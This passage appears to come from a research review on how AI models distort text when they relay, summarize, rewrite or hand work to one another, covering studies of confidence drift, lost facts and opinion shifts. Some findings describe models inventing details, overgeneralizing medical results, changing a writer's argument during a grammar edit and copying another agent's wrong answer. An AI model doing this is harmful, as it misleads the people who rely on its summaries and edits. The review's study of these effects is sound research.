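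## Do confidence, viewpoints, emotion and stated values move toward a default?

Perez and colleagues found attractors for toxicity and positivity, which both concern how pleasant a text is. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked whether relays also change how sure a text sounds, whose views it reports, which political arguments it contains and what emotions it expresses. They found clear convergence for confidence, but their evidence on the other properties is weaker than the averages suggest. Studies of single rewrites indicate that the default depends on the task. News summaries tend to become more neutral, while opinion pieces can become more forceful.

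Ghafouri and Ferrara used the 100-step relay described earlier in all five of their studies, with 100 chains per condition. Each copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote for the next AI agent. At step 101, they instead instructed the model to share the text with a human reader. About 200 people per study then read either the original or a version from step 101.

### Facts and confidence

The news story about the city's libraries lost about two-thirds of its marked details, most of them in the first 20 steps. Sums of money and quantities lasted well, but quotations, percentages and hedges usually disappeared within three steps. Asking for a version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

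In this chain, the model appears to have substituted material as well as deleting it, contrary to Ghafouri and Ferrara's description. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the library project warned of rising costs and cited a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the final version, which readers saw, the councilman is gone and the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". The project also starts in January 2024, a year that the original never mentioned.

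The confidence scores of the ten passages on artificial sweeteners moved toward a common value of about 4.4. The hedged passages rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones fell by 1.3 to 2.6. Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the larger falls as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming. However, the most assertive passage started 2.8 points above 4.4 and the most hedged one only 2.0 points below it, so an equally strong pull from both sides would also produce larger falls than rises.

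These results seem to conflict. If hedges vanish within a step or so, texts should end up highly confident, not moderately confident. One explanation is that the first study searched for particular phrases, such as "likely to increase". The final library story lacks that phrase but contains "potential" and "a high probability", so the model can drop one hedge and write another. Also, the hedges in the library story belonged to side remarks. When the model dropped a whole remark, its hedge went too, without making any surviving claim more certain. But in the sweetener passages, uncertainty was much of the message. A text that scores 4.4 can still contain hedges, since a passage that used words like "generally" and "typically" scored only slightly lower.

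The passages converged on a similar, measured level of confidence, but not necessarily on the same claims. In the versions that readers saw, the originally hedged passage reported that people who use sweeteners typically make up for the saved calories later in the day, while the originally assertive one stated plainly that sweeteners help people eat fewer calories and manage their weight. On a seven-point scale, readers' willingness to use sweeteners differed by 0.4 points between the two originals and by 0.8 between the two final versions, though the change behind this increase was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06).

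### Viewpoints without people

The third study started from a balanced text on data privacy, which attributed three perspectives to the people who held them and acknowledged that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, and 59% of the texts still mentioned trade-offs. The model often turned the views into a framework. The version that readers saw lists three numbered trade-offs in managing personal data, such as "Utility vs. Security", and no longer describes any disagreement between people.

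The 0.91 figure may exaggerate the loss, because a perspective counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared. A view that the model kept but reworded could have counted as missing.

An automated judge also rated how far each text presented a framework instead of people's views. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29 on a five-point scale. The final standard deviation was 1.88, close to the maximum of about 1.98 that is possible with that average, so the chains must have split into two groups, with most final texts scoring close to 1 or close to 5. The average for advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model reorganized the issue without taking sides. But the standard deviation for advocacy was 1.46, so at least a few texts must have been strongly prescriptive.

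All these chains began with the same text, so they show drift toward frameworks in many cases but not convergence.

### Did political arguments survive equally?

For the fourth study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in single-family neighborhoods and another about hosting controversial speakers at universities. Each text had four paragraphs, with a strong and a weak argument for each side. They labeled arguments as strong or weak based on earlier research into which arguments come readily to mind and seem relevant to people, and a language model's ratings matched these labels. To measure how much of each argument survived, they chose eight keywords for it and calculated the fraction that remained.

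After 100 steps, the strong arguments kept 25% of their keywords and the weak ones 14%. Supporting arguments kept 19% and opposing ones 20%, a difference well within what chance could produce. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the relay filtered arguments by quality, not ideology.

Both results could come largely from the keyword lists. The final text on campus speakers that readers saw contains only a "four-pillar framework" of free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation, plus a sentence about balancing them. It gives no reasons for anything. "Free expression" matches two keywords, because the list includes both "free expression" and "expression", and "physical safety" also matches two. With exact matching, the weak arguments get one keyword each. A text that merely names all four arguments would therefore score

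strong: 2/8 = 0.25, weak: 1/8 ≈ 0.13

supporting: (2 + 1)/16 ≈ 0.19, opposing: (2 + 1)/16 ≈ 0.19

These are almost exactly the averages that Ghafouri and Ferrara report. If many chains ended in lists like this, the reasoning had disappeared from both sides, and the strong arguments' lead came mostly from the scoring method.

When each argument went through the relay alone, the strong ones had a small lead on housing and none on campus speakers. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that strong arguments have an advantage when arguments compete for space. That may be true, but a model is also less likely to produce a list of headings from a text with only one argument.

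Equal survival of keywords is a limited test of political neutrality. "Supporting" doesn't correspond to one political camp, so a left-leaning model might favor the apartments and oppose the speaker, and the two biases would cancel in the average. This is unlikely here, because the gap was below 0.01 for each issue separately. A more serious problem is that keywords don't show which side a text takes, so a one-sided argument could become neutral, or even change sides, and keep its score.

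### Emotion, and the effect of the audience

In the fifth study, the source was a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions, from flat to ecstatic, and had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rate their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. The two most intense versions fell the furthest, from 6.75 to 3.65 and from 5.05 to 1.50. The flattest version also dropped, from 2.30 to 1.06. That doesn't fit Ghafouri and Ferrara's comparison of the relay to a thermostat set at about 2, which would have kept this version from falling much. The relay muted emotion but brought the posts only partly together, with final averages still ranging from 1.06 to 3.65. The simple loss of emotional words could account for much of this change.

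Loss cannot explain how the flat post changed in the version that readers saw. The original gave March 15 as the writer's last day at the old job. The final version made it the start date of the new one and added a search for housing in three named areas near the light rail, which the post had not mentioned. Someone moving to Seattle for a tech job might well ask about such housing, so the addition looks like the effect of a model prior, though this is only one example.

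Another set of posts expressed five different emotions. The table gives the share of texts in which the original emotion was still the main one.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps between agents | After one more step, for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety lasted through 100 steps, so the relay did not give every post the same mood. Disgust mostly turned into hope (61%) or anxiety (33%). But the judge had to pick one of the five emotions, with no neutral option, so a bland note about a new job may have counted as hopeful.

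Asking the model once to write for a human changed the anxious and angry posts more than passing them between agents for 100 steps did, and many of them became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model treats "helpful to a human" as meaning "positive". Whatever the reason, it is hard to say that the model has a single emotional default, because the same weights produced very different results from the same kind of post when the prompt named a different audience.

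### What readers noticed

People who read the final library story answered 42% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and only 1% could identify the councilman who had objected. They found both sweetener passages more credible after the relay, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. But the originals were oddly worded, with phrases such as "perhaps theoretically possible" in one and "irrefutable fact" in the other. Toning down such wording would make almost any passage more credible, so the result may not carry over to ordinary writing.

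Readers also noticed some of the damage. They felt less well informed by the final library story and found the emotional posts less genuine. Their rating of the campus text's fairness fell from 6.46 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale. Their support for the library project and for hosting the speaker barely changed, though they were less confident in their view on the speaker.

All of these findings come from one model, one relay instruction and a handful of texts. Few deployed chains have anything like 100 steps, but some changes happened early. After ten steps, only 16% of the disgusted posts still read as disgusted. The automated judges are also a weak point. When GPT-OSS-20B rated the same ecstatic post 20 times, its ratings averaged 5.95 with a standard deviation of 2.11, which is only possible if some were near the bottom of the scale. Averaging over many chains removes such noise, but not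 any bias that the judge and Gemini share. Ghafouri and Ferrara also didn't measure what Gemini writes about these topics without a source. The convergence on 4.4 is therefore good evidence of an attractor, but doesn't establish that the attractor is Gemini's prior.

### Science summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee compared scientific texts with summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped quantities ("the treatment is effective"), used the present tense for a past result, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

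The study recorded changes in both directions, so we can distinguish drift from random error. Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 had narrow conclusions and 20 had broad ones. The table shows how often several models switched between the two when asked simply for a summary. The last column extrapolates the long-run share of broad conclusions, using the same formula as for the clerks and their caveats. For ChatGPT-4o, for example, the chances of switching are 48/80 = 0.6 toward broad and 3/20 = 0.15 toward narrow, so the long-run share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15) = 80%.

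| Model | Narrow became broad | Broad became narrow | Broad after one summary | Broad in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 89% | 90% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 46% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 31% | 54% |

The extrapolation assumes that a model would treat its own summaries as it treated the abstracts, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not test. The figures for broad conclusions also rest on only 20 abstracts. Still, the first three models show a clear drift, and Llama would nearly reach its endpoint after one step. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking may no longer hold.

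This drift toward broad claims is compatible with a default of moderate confidence, because a summary can sound cautious while applying a result to far more people than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broad claims often still contained words such as "suggests" or "may".

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them overgeneralize more, and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the number of narrow conclusions that became broad fell from 14 to 8. The prohibitions that helped in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains named the specific changes to avoid. A model asked only to be accurate may not treat a change from "helped these patients" to "helps patients" as an error.

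### News summaries become more neutral

A much larger study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), examined politics and emotion in AI news summaries. It compared 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets with summaries by the AI features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and about 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. Leaving out loaded phrases could by itself produce this movement toward the middle.

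Articles favorable to Republicans lost that stance in 41% of summaries, while articles hostile to them lost theirs in 23%. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suspect that journalists express favor and hostility toward Republicans in different ways, which would make one easier to drop than the other. Even if political bias isn't the cause, the difference could have a political effect in a chain of summaries. If the same rates applied at every step, about 20% of the favorable stances would remain after three summaries, compared with 46% of the hostile ones.

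The direction of change also varied by emotion. The summaries toned down anger for 56% of the articles that expressed it and added it for only 2% of the others. They toned down fear for 21% of the articles that expressed it but added it for 12% of the others.

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found that summaries by nine models collapsed toward the political center, though Grok 4 was the most likely to express a slant. The models' ratings of articles collapsed toward the center too, so a study that uses a model as the judge could overstate the convergence. Xia and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their automated ratings against human ones.

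Summaries also lose moral language, but instructions can preserve some of it. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, used news articles in which people had marked the morally charged words, such as those campaigners used to condemn a climate plan. Llama 3 70B kept about 5.9 of these words in an ordinary summary, 6.5 when told to preserve the article's moral framing, and 10.0 when the prompt listed the words. Human readers noticed less of a difference, rating the preservation of moral framing at 3.15 out of 5 for ordinary summaries and 3.33 with the list. These results don't show that the model replaced the journalists' moral priorities with others.

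Summaries can also add a slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested 27 summarization models for framing (emphasizing some aspects of an issue over others). It found elevated levels of framing even in science and public health, where readers normally expect neutral language.

### Opinion pieces become more forceful

The default looks different when AI helps someone express an opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. On 100-point scales, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in the AI-assisted version. They also seemed more hopeful and less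 angry.

The confidence scores rose and also converged. Writers who had seemed unsure gained about 18 points, while those who had already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. Random variation in the ratings could explain part of that difference, but the overall spread of scores also shrank, from 24.1 to 20.5. So confidence again moved toward a common level, but this time a high one. The moderate default that Ghafouri and Ferrara found may therefore be specific to the task of passing on information.

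The models also distorted writers' opinions more when they had less information, as the theory predicts. The average distortion was 10.5 points when a model was given only the writer's level of agreement with the proposal, and 4.8 when it was given a full paragraph to rewrite. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the shift toward extreme opinions, and the writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time.

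Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among heavy users, nearly 70% more essays took no side. The participants chose how much to use the model, though, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the models were always given the writer's position, whereas someone who asks for a whole essay may never state one. A model could well write a forceful essay when given a position and a balanced one otherwise.

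Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models shifted the essays in much the same direction, whereas the students' own revisions had varied widely. The models roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative language, so the editing did not mute emotion. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change an argument. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps" from the conclusion that America was not ready.

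### Do edits follow the model's own opinions?

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, come closest to measuring models' prior on values separately from their edits. They asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning, and scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They also asked the models for their own statements on each topic. The models' opinions correlated moderately with the direction they moved people's posts (*r* = 0.41). Belem and colleagues found no such link between models' views on scientific claims and the changes the models made to those claims' certainty.

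A correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and on atheism the models tended to move posts against their own stated view. Gemma 3 12B made posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more favorable, as it did for every other topic except atheism. This looks more like a general tendency to write enthusiastic posts than a political position.

When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the prompt, the shift in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. They found a similar effect in a version of the X feature that uses Grok to explain posts. Grok backed up posts opposing abortion more often than posts supporting abortion rights, mostly because of one guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the difference was no longer significant.

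To estimate the effect over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a social network in which a model edits people's posts. In the simplest version, an edit turns an opinion *x* into

*m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·ν

where ν is the opinion that the model leaves unchanged and *m* is the share of any difference from ν that survives the edit. Each person then combines the edited opinions of others with their own original opinion, to which they give weight λ. This has the same form as the earlier example of writers who can reread the source, with people's original opinions in the role of the source. Under some simplifying assumptions about the network, the final shift in the average opinion is

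(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

times the shift from a single edit. If λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, for instance, the result is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9 times. In simulations on real network data, with edits modeled on Gemma's, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large. These figures show how a small bias could accumulate if people adopt the opinions they read. They aren't evidence that people do.

None of these studies follows a moral or political position through a chain of real models and checks where it ends. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran long chains but counted keywords instead of scoring positions. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored positions and measured the models' own opinions, but only for single edits. A direct test would send posts from both sides of an issue through the same chain, score their stance at every step, and compare the final scores with a separate measurement of the model's own position.

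## What is lost when AI agents hand work to one another?

In the relays described so far, models only had to retell a text. An agent that receives a handoff must act on it, so researchers can measure the damage by how well that agent performs. The results of two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on how severe the damage is. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 90.7% with one agent to 22.5% with a chain of five. But in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, a capable model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts when work instructions passed through six agents.

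### Questions that most of the chain never saw

The test used 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. A single copy of GPT-4.1 mini saw each question and answered it. In a chain of three, the first agent saw the question but had instructions not to answer it. It wrote two or three paragraphs on what the question asked and which fields of knowledge were relevant. The second agent read only those paragraphs and reasoned about the options, and the third read only the second agent's text and picked a letter.

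Most of the accuracy disappeared at the first handoff. Chains of two agents scored 41.2%, chains of three 43.5% and chains of five 22.5%. The last figure is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, but the difference probably means little. Each question went through the chain ten times, and ten answers to the same question aren't independent evidence. An agent that cannot see the options may also favor one letter, in which case its score depends on how often that letter is right. Such a habit would be a prior in a very simple sense, and one could detect it by counting how often the agent chose each letter, but accuracy alone shows only that the information was lost.

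Ao and colleagues also derive a limit on what such chains can do. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *M*₀ the original question and *M*₁ to *M*ₗ the successive messages. Suppose an ideal reader assigns a probability to each option, and we score the reader by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The total loss along the chain is then

*I*(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*ₗ₋₁ | *M*ₗ)

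where each term is the information about the answer that one message contains and the next one lacks. For example, suppose that the question fully determines the answer, the first message narrows it down to two equally likely options, and the second message leaves all four open. Each handoff has cost one bit, and the best possible accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50% and then to 25%. No term can be negative, so an agent that only rereads and rewrites a message cannot make up for an earlier omission. It would need new information, such as a test result or the source itself.

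This result sets an upper limit on performance, but it doesn't imply that long chains must fail. If every agent copied the question word for word, every term would be zero. The experiment went wrong because the first agent left out the options, which its instructions gave it little reason to include.

In another version, the first agent passed on its probabilities for the four options. Three-agent chains then scored 75.2% on 50 of the questions, compared with 58.1% for prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the message format. But an agent that states its probabilities has in effect answered the question, which it was not allowed to do in the prose version, so the two versions differed in task as well as format. A revision of the paper in October 2026 replaced these experiments with ones in which agents can return to the source records.

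### Twelve facts and five formats

The handoffs in *Faithful, Not Corrective* were short briefs for jobs such as moving a company to new software. A program wrote each brief from twelve invented facts, such as who owned the task, how many days remained or which step had to come first. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to write out the complete brief again in the same format. There were five formats:

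- ordinary prose
- prose with an instruction to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a standard data format, with six fixed headings such as "people" and "constraints"
- triples of subject, relation and object
- a list of labels and values

After six handoffs between agents running the strong relay model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a separate copy of the model could still answer 97.3 to 100% of the questions about the facts, depending on the format. Prose with the instruction to be precise scored 100% and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Most of the small losses occurred when the first agent converted the brief, not when later agents copied it. Asking each agent to analyze the most urgent part of the job before passing it on made the output 24 to 53% longer but changed the scores by less than two points.

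The weak relay was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, small enough to run on a home computer. The table shows the share of facts that its messages still contained word for word.

| Format | After one handoff | After six | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, told to be precise | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Ordinary prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
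| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Labels and values | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

The small model had trouble writing JSON, but most of the facts that made it into the first message were kept in later ones. The fixed headings may help by giving each fact a set place. It may also help that the model was probably trained on a lot of JSON, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. For a short chain, an instruction to be precise seems better than JSON. JSON might overtake it after nine or ten handoffs if each kept losing facts at its own rate, but the chains stopped at six.

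For three formats, the weak model's messages scored lower when the grader had to answer questions from them than when a program searched them for the original wording. The words were sometimes still there but probably no longer attached to the right fact, like the £50,000 in the lorry story, so omission doesn't explain all of the damage.

The experiment also tested whether structured formats repair errors. Halfway through the weak model's chains, a program replaced the owner's name with a wrong one, for instance "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". Three handoffs later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. In parallel chains without the swap, the correct name survived in 86 to 100%. The model thus preserved the wrong name about as often as the correct one. The swap did not measurably reduce the survival of the other eleven facts.

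No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the message contradicted it. The result also isn't evidence against drift toward a prior, because a model has little reason to expect one of these names more than the other. A better test would replace a typical value with an odd one in some chains and an odd value with a typical one in others. If models drift toward what they expect, the typical values should last longer.

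### Does a collapse require a weak model?

*Faithful, Not Corrective* explains the conflict by saying that accuracy collapses only if the relay is weak or the agents have to transform the content. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% on its own, so it is unlikely to have been too weak for the questions. The remaining explanation is transformation, which fits because the first agent in those chains had to write an analysis instead of passing the question on.

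By the formula above, the success of a handoff depends on whether the message keeps the information needed for the next decision. "Transformation" is therefore too broad a description of what went wrong. DeepSeek transformed a brief into JSON almost without loss, and a French translation of the exam questions would probably have preserved most of the accuracy.

The two experiments also measure losses differently. A brief that loses one of its twelve facts still scores 92%, whereas a multiple-choice question without its options is almost useless. Equally careless agents could therefore score well in one experiment and badly in the other.

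A direct test would use one model and change only its instructions, such as by telling the first agent in the exam chains to copy out the question and options before its analysis. If accuracy then stayed near 90%, the original instructions caused the drop. Evidence from other relays also suggests that instructions cause losses. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a capable model, kept only about a third of the details in the library story when prompted for "the important parts". Most real handoffs use similar instructions, so the near-perfect copying of briefs is a best case.

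### Handing over unfinished work

An agent passing on a brief already has the facts in front of it, but an agent handing over work in the middle of a task must also work out what its own experience means. Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games, or "worlds", whose rules the agents had to discover.

In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the player has made one other move in between. The game ends if three moves pass without success. None of these rules appear on the screen. Players score from 0 to 5 according to how far they get.

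Liu compared two arrangements. In the first, one agent played eight games, or "lives", and remembered everything. In the second, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The layout changed with every life but the rules did not, so a note helped only if it contained something general. In principle, 300 characters were enough for that, since every model averaged at least 4.6 points with a note of this length from the worlds' designer, and at most 2.2 without any information.

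| Model | One agent with full memory | Chain of agents with notes | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.22 | 1.79 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 48% |

The scores are averages for the fifth to eighth lives. The last column compares the shortfall with the model's gain from its history. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.21 without any information. Memory raised its score by 2.36 points, and the chain's gain was 0.44 points smaller. By its eighth life, a typical chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. But in the human experiment on which Liu based the design, chains of players learned about as fast as individuals. The human players had a simpler job in one respect, because the situation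 did not change from one player to the next.

### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

A chain with notes differs from a single agent in three ways: the agent changes, the note has to be short, and each writer has seen only the previous note and one life. To separate these effects, Liu ran two further chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives and no note. In the other, each new agent received a 300-character note, but its writer could consult that record.

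The total loss is then the sum of three differences:

(single agent − full record) + (full record − note from record) + (note from record − note from note)

The first difference is the loss from changing the agent, the second is the loss from compressing once, and the third is the loss from compressing repeatedly. The table shows these losses in points for the ten worlds in which each model lost the most.

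| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Writing each note from the record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was worse at summarizing a long record.

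The 82% figure is high partly because GPT-6 Astra did better with a record of other agents' lives than with its own memories, which makes the total smaller. Compared with the full-record chain, repeated compression accounts for 1.08 of 1.80 points, or 60%. Liu also picked these worlds because the ordinary chains had done badly in them. Some of those chains must have been unlucky, so almost any new set of chains would have scored higher. The results for all 56 worlds avoid this problem, and in them GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 points (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64) of 0.64, or about 61%. The remedy does work, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

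Longer notes helped too. In its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with notes of 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but did no better with 3,000. A writer with access to the record scored 3.47 with 300 characters and gained nothing from a longer note. A long note can carry observations that its writer did not understand but a later agent might, which is unnecessary when the record is available.

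Better instructions made little difference. Liu asked the agents for a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Such a ledger resembles the reports of plausibility that, in theory, let a chain accumulate knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 with these ledgers, slightly less than with ordinary notes. A writer who has seen only one life and a short note may not have enough evidence to fill in a useful ledger.

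This fits Liu's explanation that a note can contain only what its writer has worked out. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost almost nothing (0.03 points) in the 13 worlds that a single agent solved within two lives, but lost 1.01 points in the 23 that a single agent took more than four lives to solve or never solved. Some rules become visible only when someone compares several lives, and no one can do that if each writer discards the observations it can't explain.

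### An endpoint without a prior

Liu relates these findings to iterated learning, but the notes look more like loss than drift toward a prior. The games used made-up words so that models could not rely on their training. After several lives, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes left out rules more often than they misstated them, and only 6% of the rules were misstated. In the model's ten worst worlds, 18% of the claims in the notes were false. If these false claims resembled the rules of well-known games, that would suggest a prior, but Liu's categories (true rule, false claim or record of a single game) don't show whether they did.

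The notes also had a stable endpoint that did not come from a prior. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next one did so too in 89% of cases. If a note left a rule out, the next one supplied it in 14%. Ignoring false statements, the formula for the clerks and their caveats gives a long-run share of

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%

The actual share rose from 30% after the first life to 50% after the fifth and stayed there. But unlike the clerks, who added caveats because they expected them, these agents added rules because they had just discovered them. The notes level off when the agents discover rules as fast as they forget them.

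Fresh evidence also helped to remove errors. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a false statement in the next note 60% of the time, corrected it 16% of the time, and usually dropped the point otherwise. At that rate, about 22% of false statements would survive three handoffs, compared with at least 83% of the wrong names in the briefs. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. But agents in a game can notice when a rule doesn't work, and an agent that only copies a brief has no such way to catch a wrong name.

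### Documents that change hands 20 times

Agents often hand over documents they have edited. To score such edits without asking an expert to produce the correct version each time, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* follows every edit with its reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order in a new session. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference is an error.

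The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to sheet music. Each field has its own program for comparing documents. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not.

After 20 edits, or ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These three models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about 50%. These two averages are losses on a weighted score, not the share of words that were wrong. Python code was the only type of document that most models could edit almost perfectly.

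About 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lost at least ten points, while many others restored the document nearly perfectly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no loss that large. This pattern looks more like occasional serious mistakes than a steady pull toward an attractor, which would change the text a little at every step. Later sessions could not undo these mistakes because each received only the damaged document.

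Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. The benchmark counts elements such as ingredients, and treats any drop in their number as deletion and any other damage as corruption. A model that drops one ingredient and invents another would therefore appear only to have corrupted the recipe. Even so, the results show that strong models alter content as well as losing it.

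It is harder to say whether the altered content moved toward the models' expectations. The models did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on those with a varied vocabulary. A prior could cause this, because models can easily predict repetitive text. But varied text also contains more details that can go wrong, so errors with no direction would produce the same pattern. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether wrong values are more typical than the ones they replaced, for instance whether unusual quantities in recipes tend to become standard ones.

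Giving four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points. The models still rewrote many files by hand, and using the tools gave them more text to read. Removing irrelevant files from the context raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

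Current models probably do less damage than these figures suggest. The models tested are no longer the most capable ones (Liu's experiments later in 2026 already used GPT-6 Astra), and scores on DELEGATE-52 have risen quickly. The tested version of GPT-4o, released 16 months before that of GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7%. Tests of newer models should still run for many steps, because short tests can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

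### When a message overrides the evidence

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that has its own evidence can catch a bad message from another agent. The tasks were question answering, reading comprehension and database queries. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent received the draft along with everything it needed to answer correctly by itself. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the draft.

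Across five sets of tasks and five receiving models, there were 2,667 cases in which the second agent usually answered correctly without a draft from the first. Adding the draft turned 297 of these answers (11.1%) into wrong ones. The often-quoted figure of 32% is the highest rate for any single combination of model and task. In an audit of 82 overridden answers, the second agent had adopted the first agent's specific wrong answer in 77 (94%).

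The second agent mostly copied errors instead of making new ones. A shared prior could explain some of this, because two similar models may tend toward the same wrong answer. To test whether the message itself mattered, Gong and colleagues changed the conclusions of drafts while keeping the rest largely intact. Accuracy fell in all 11 combinations they tested when they made a correct conclusion wrong, and rose in all 11 when they corrected a wrong one.

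Gong and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Calling the draft "unverified tool output" instead of a colleague's work made no significant difference. When the agent got a second attempt without a draft, it rarely changed a correct answer. On database queries, GPT-4o mini abandoned 17 correct answers after seeing the draft and 2 without it. Letting the agent answer before it saw the draft did not protect it, and neither did telling it to prioritize the evidence. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse. In the reasoning they examined, agents typically cited the right evidence but then adopted the wrong answer.

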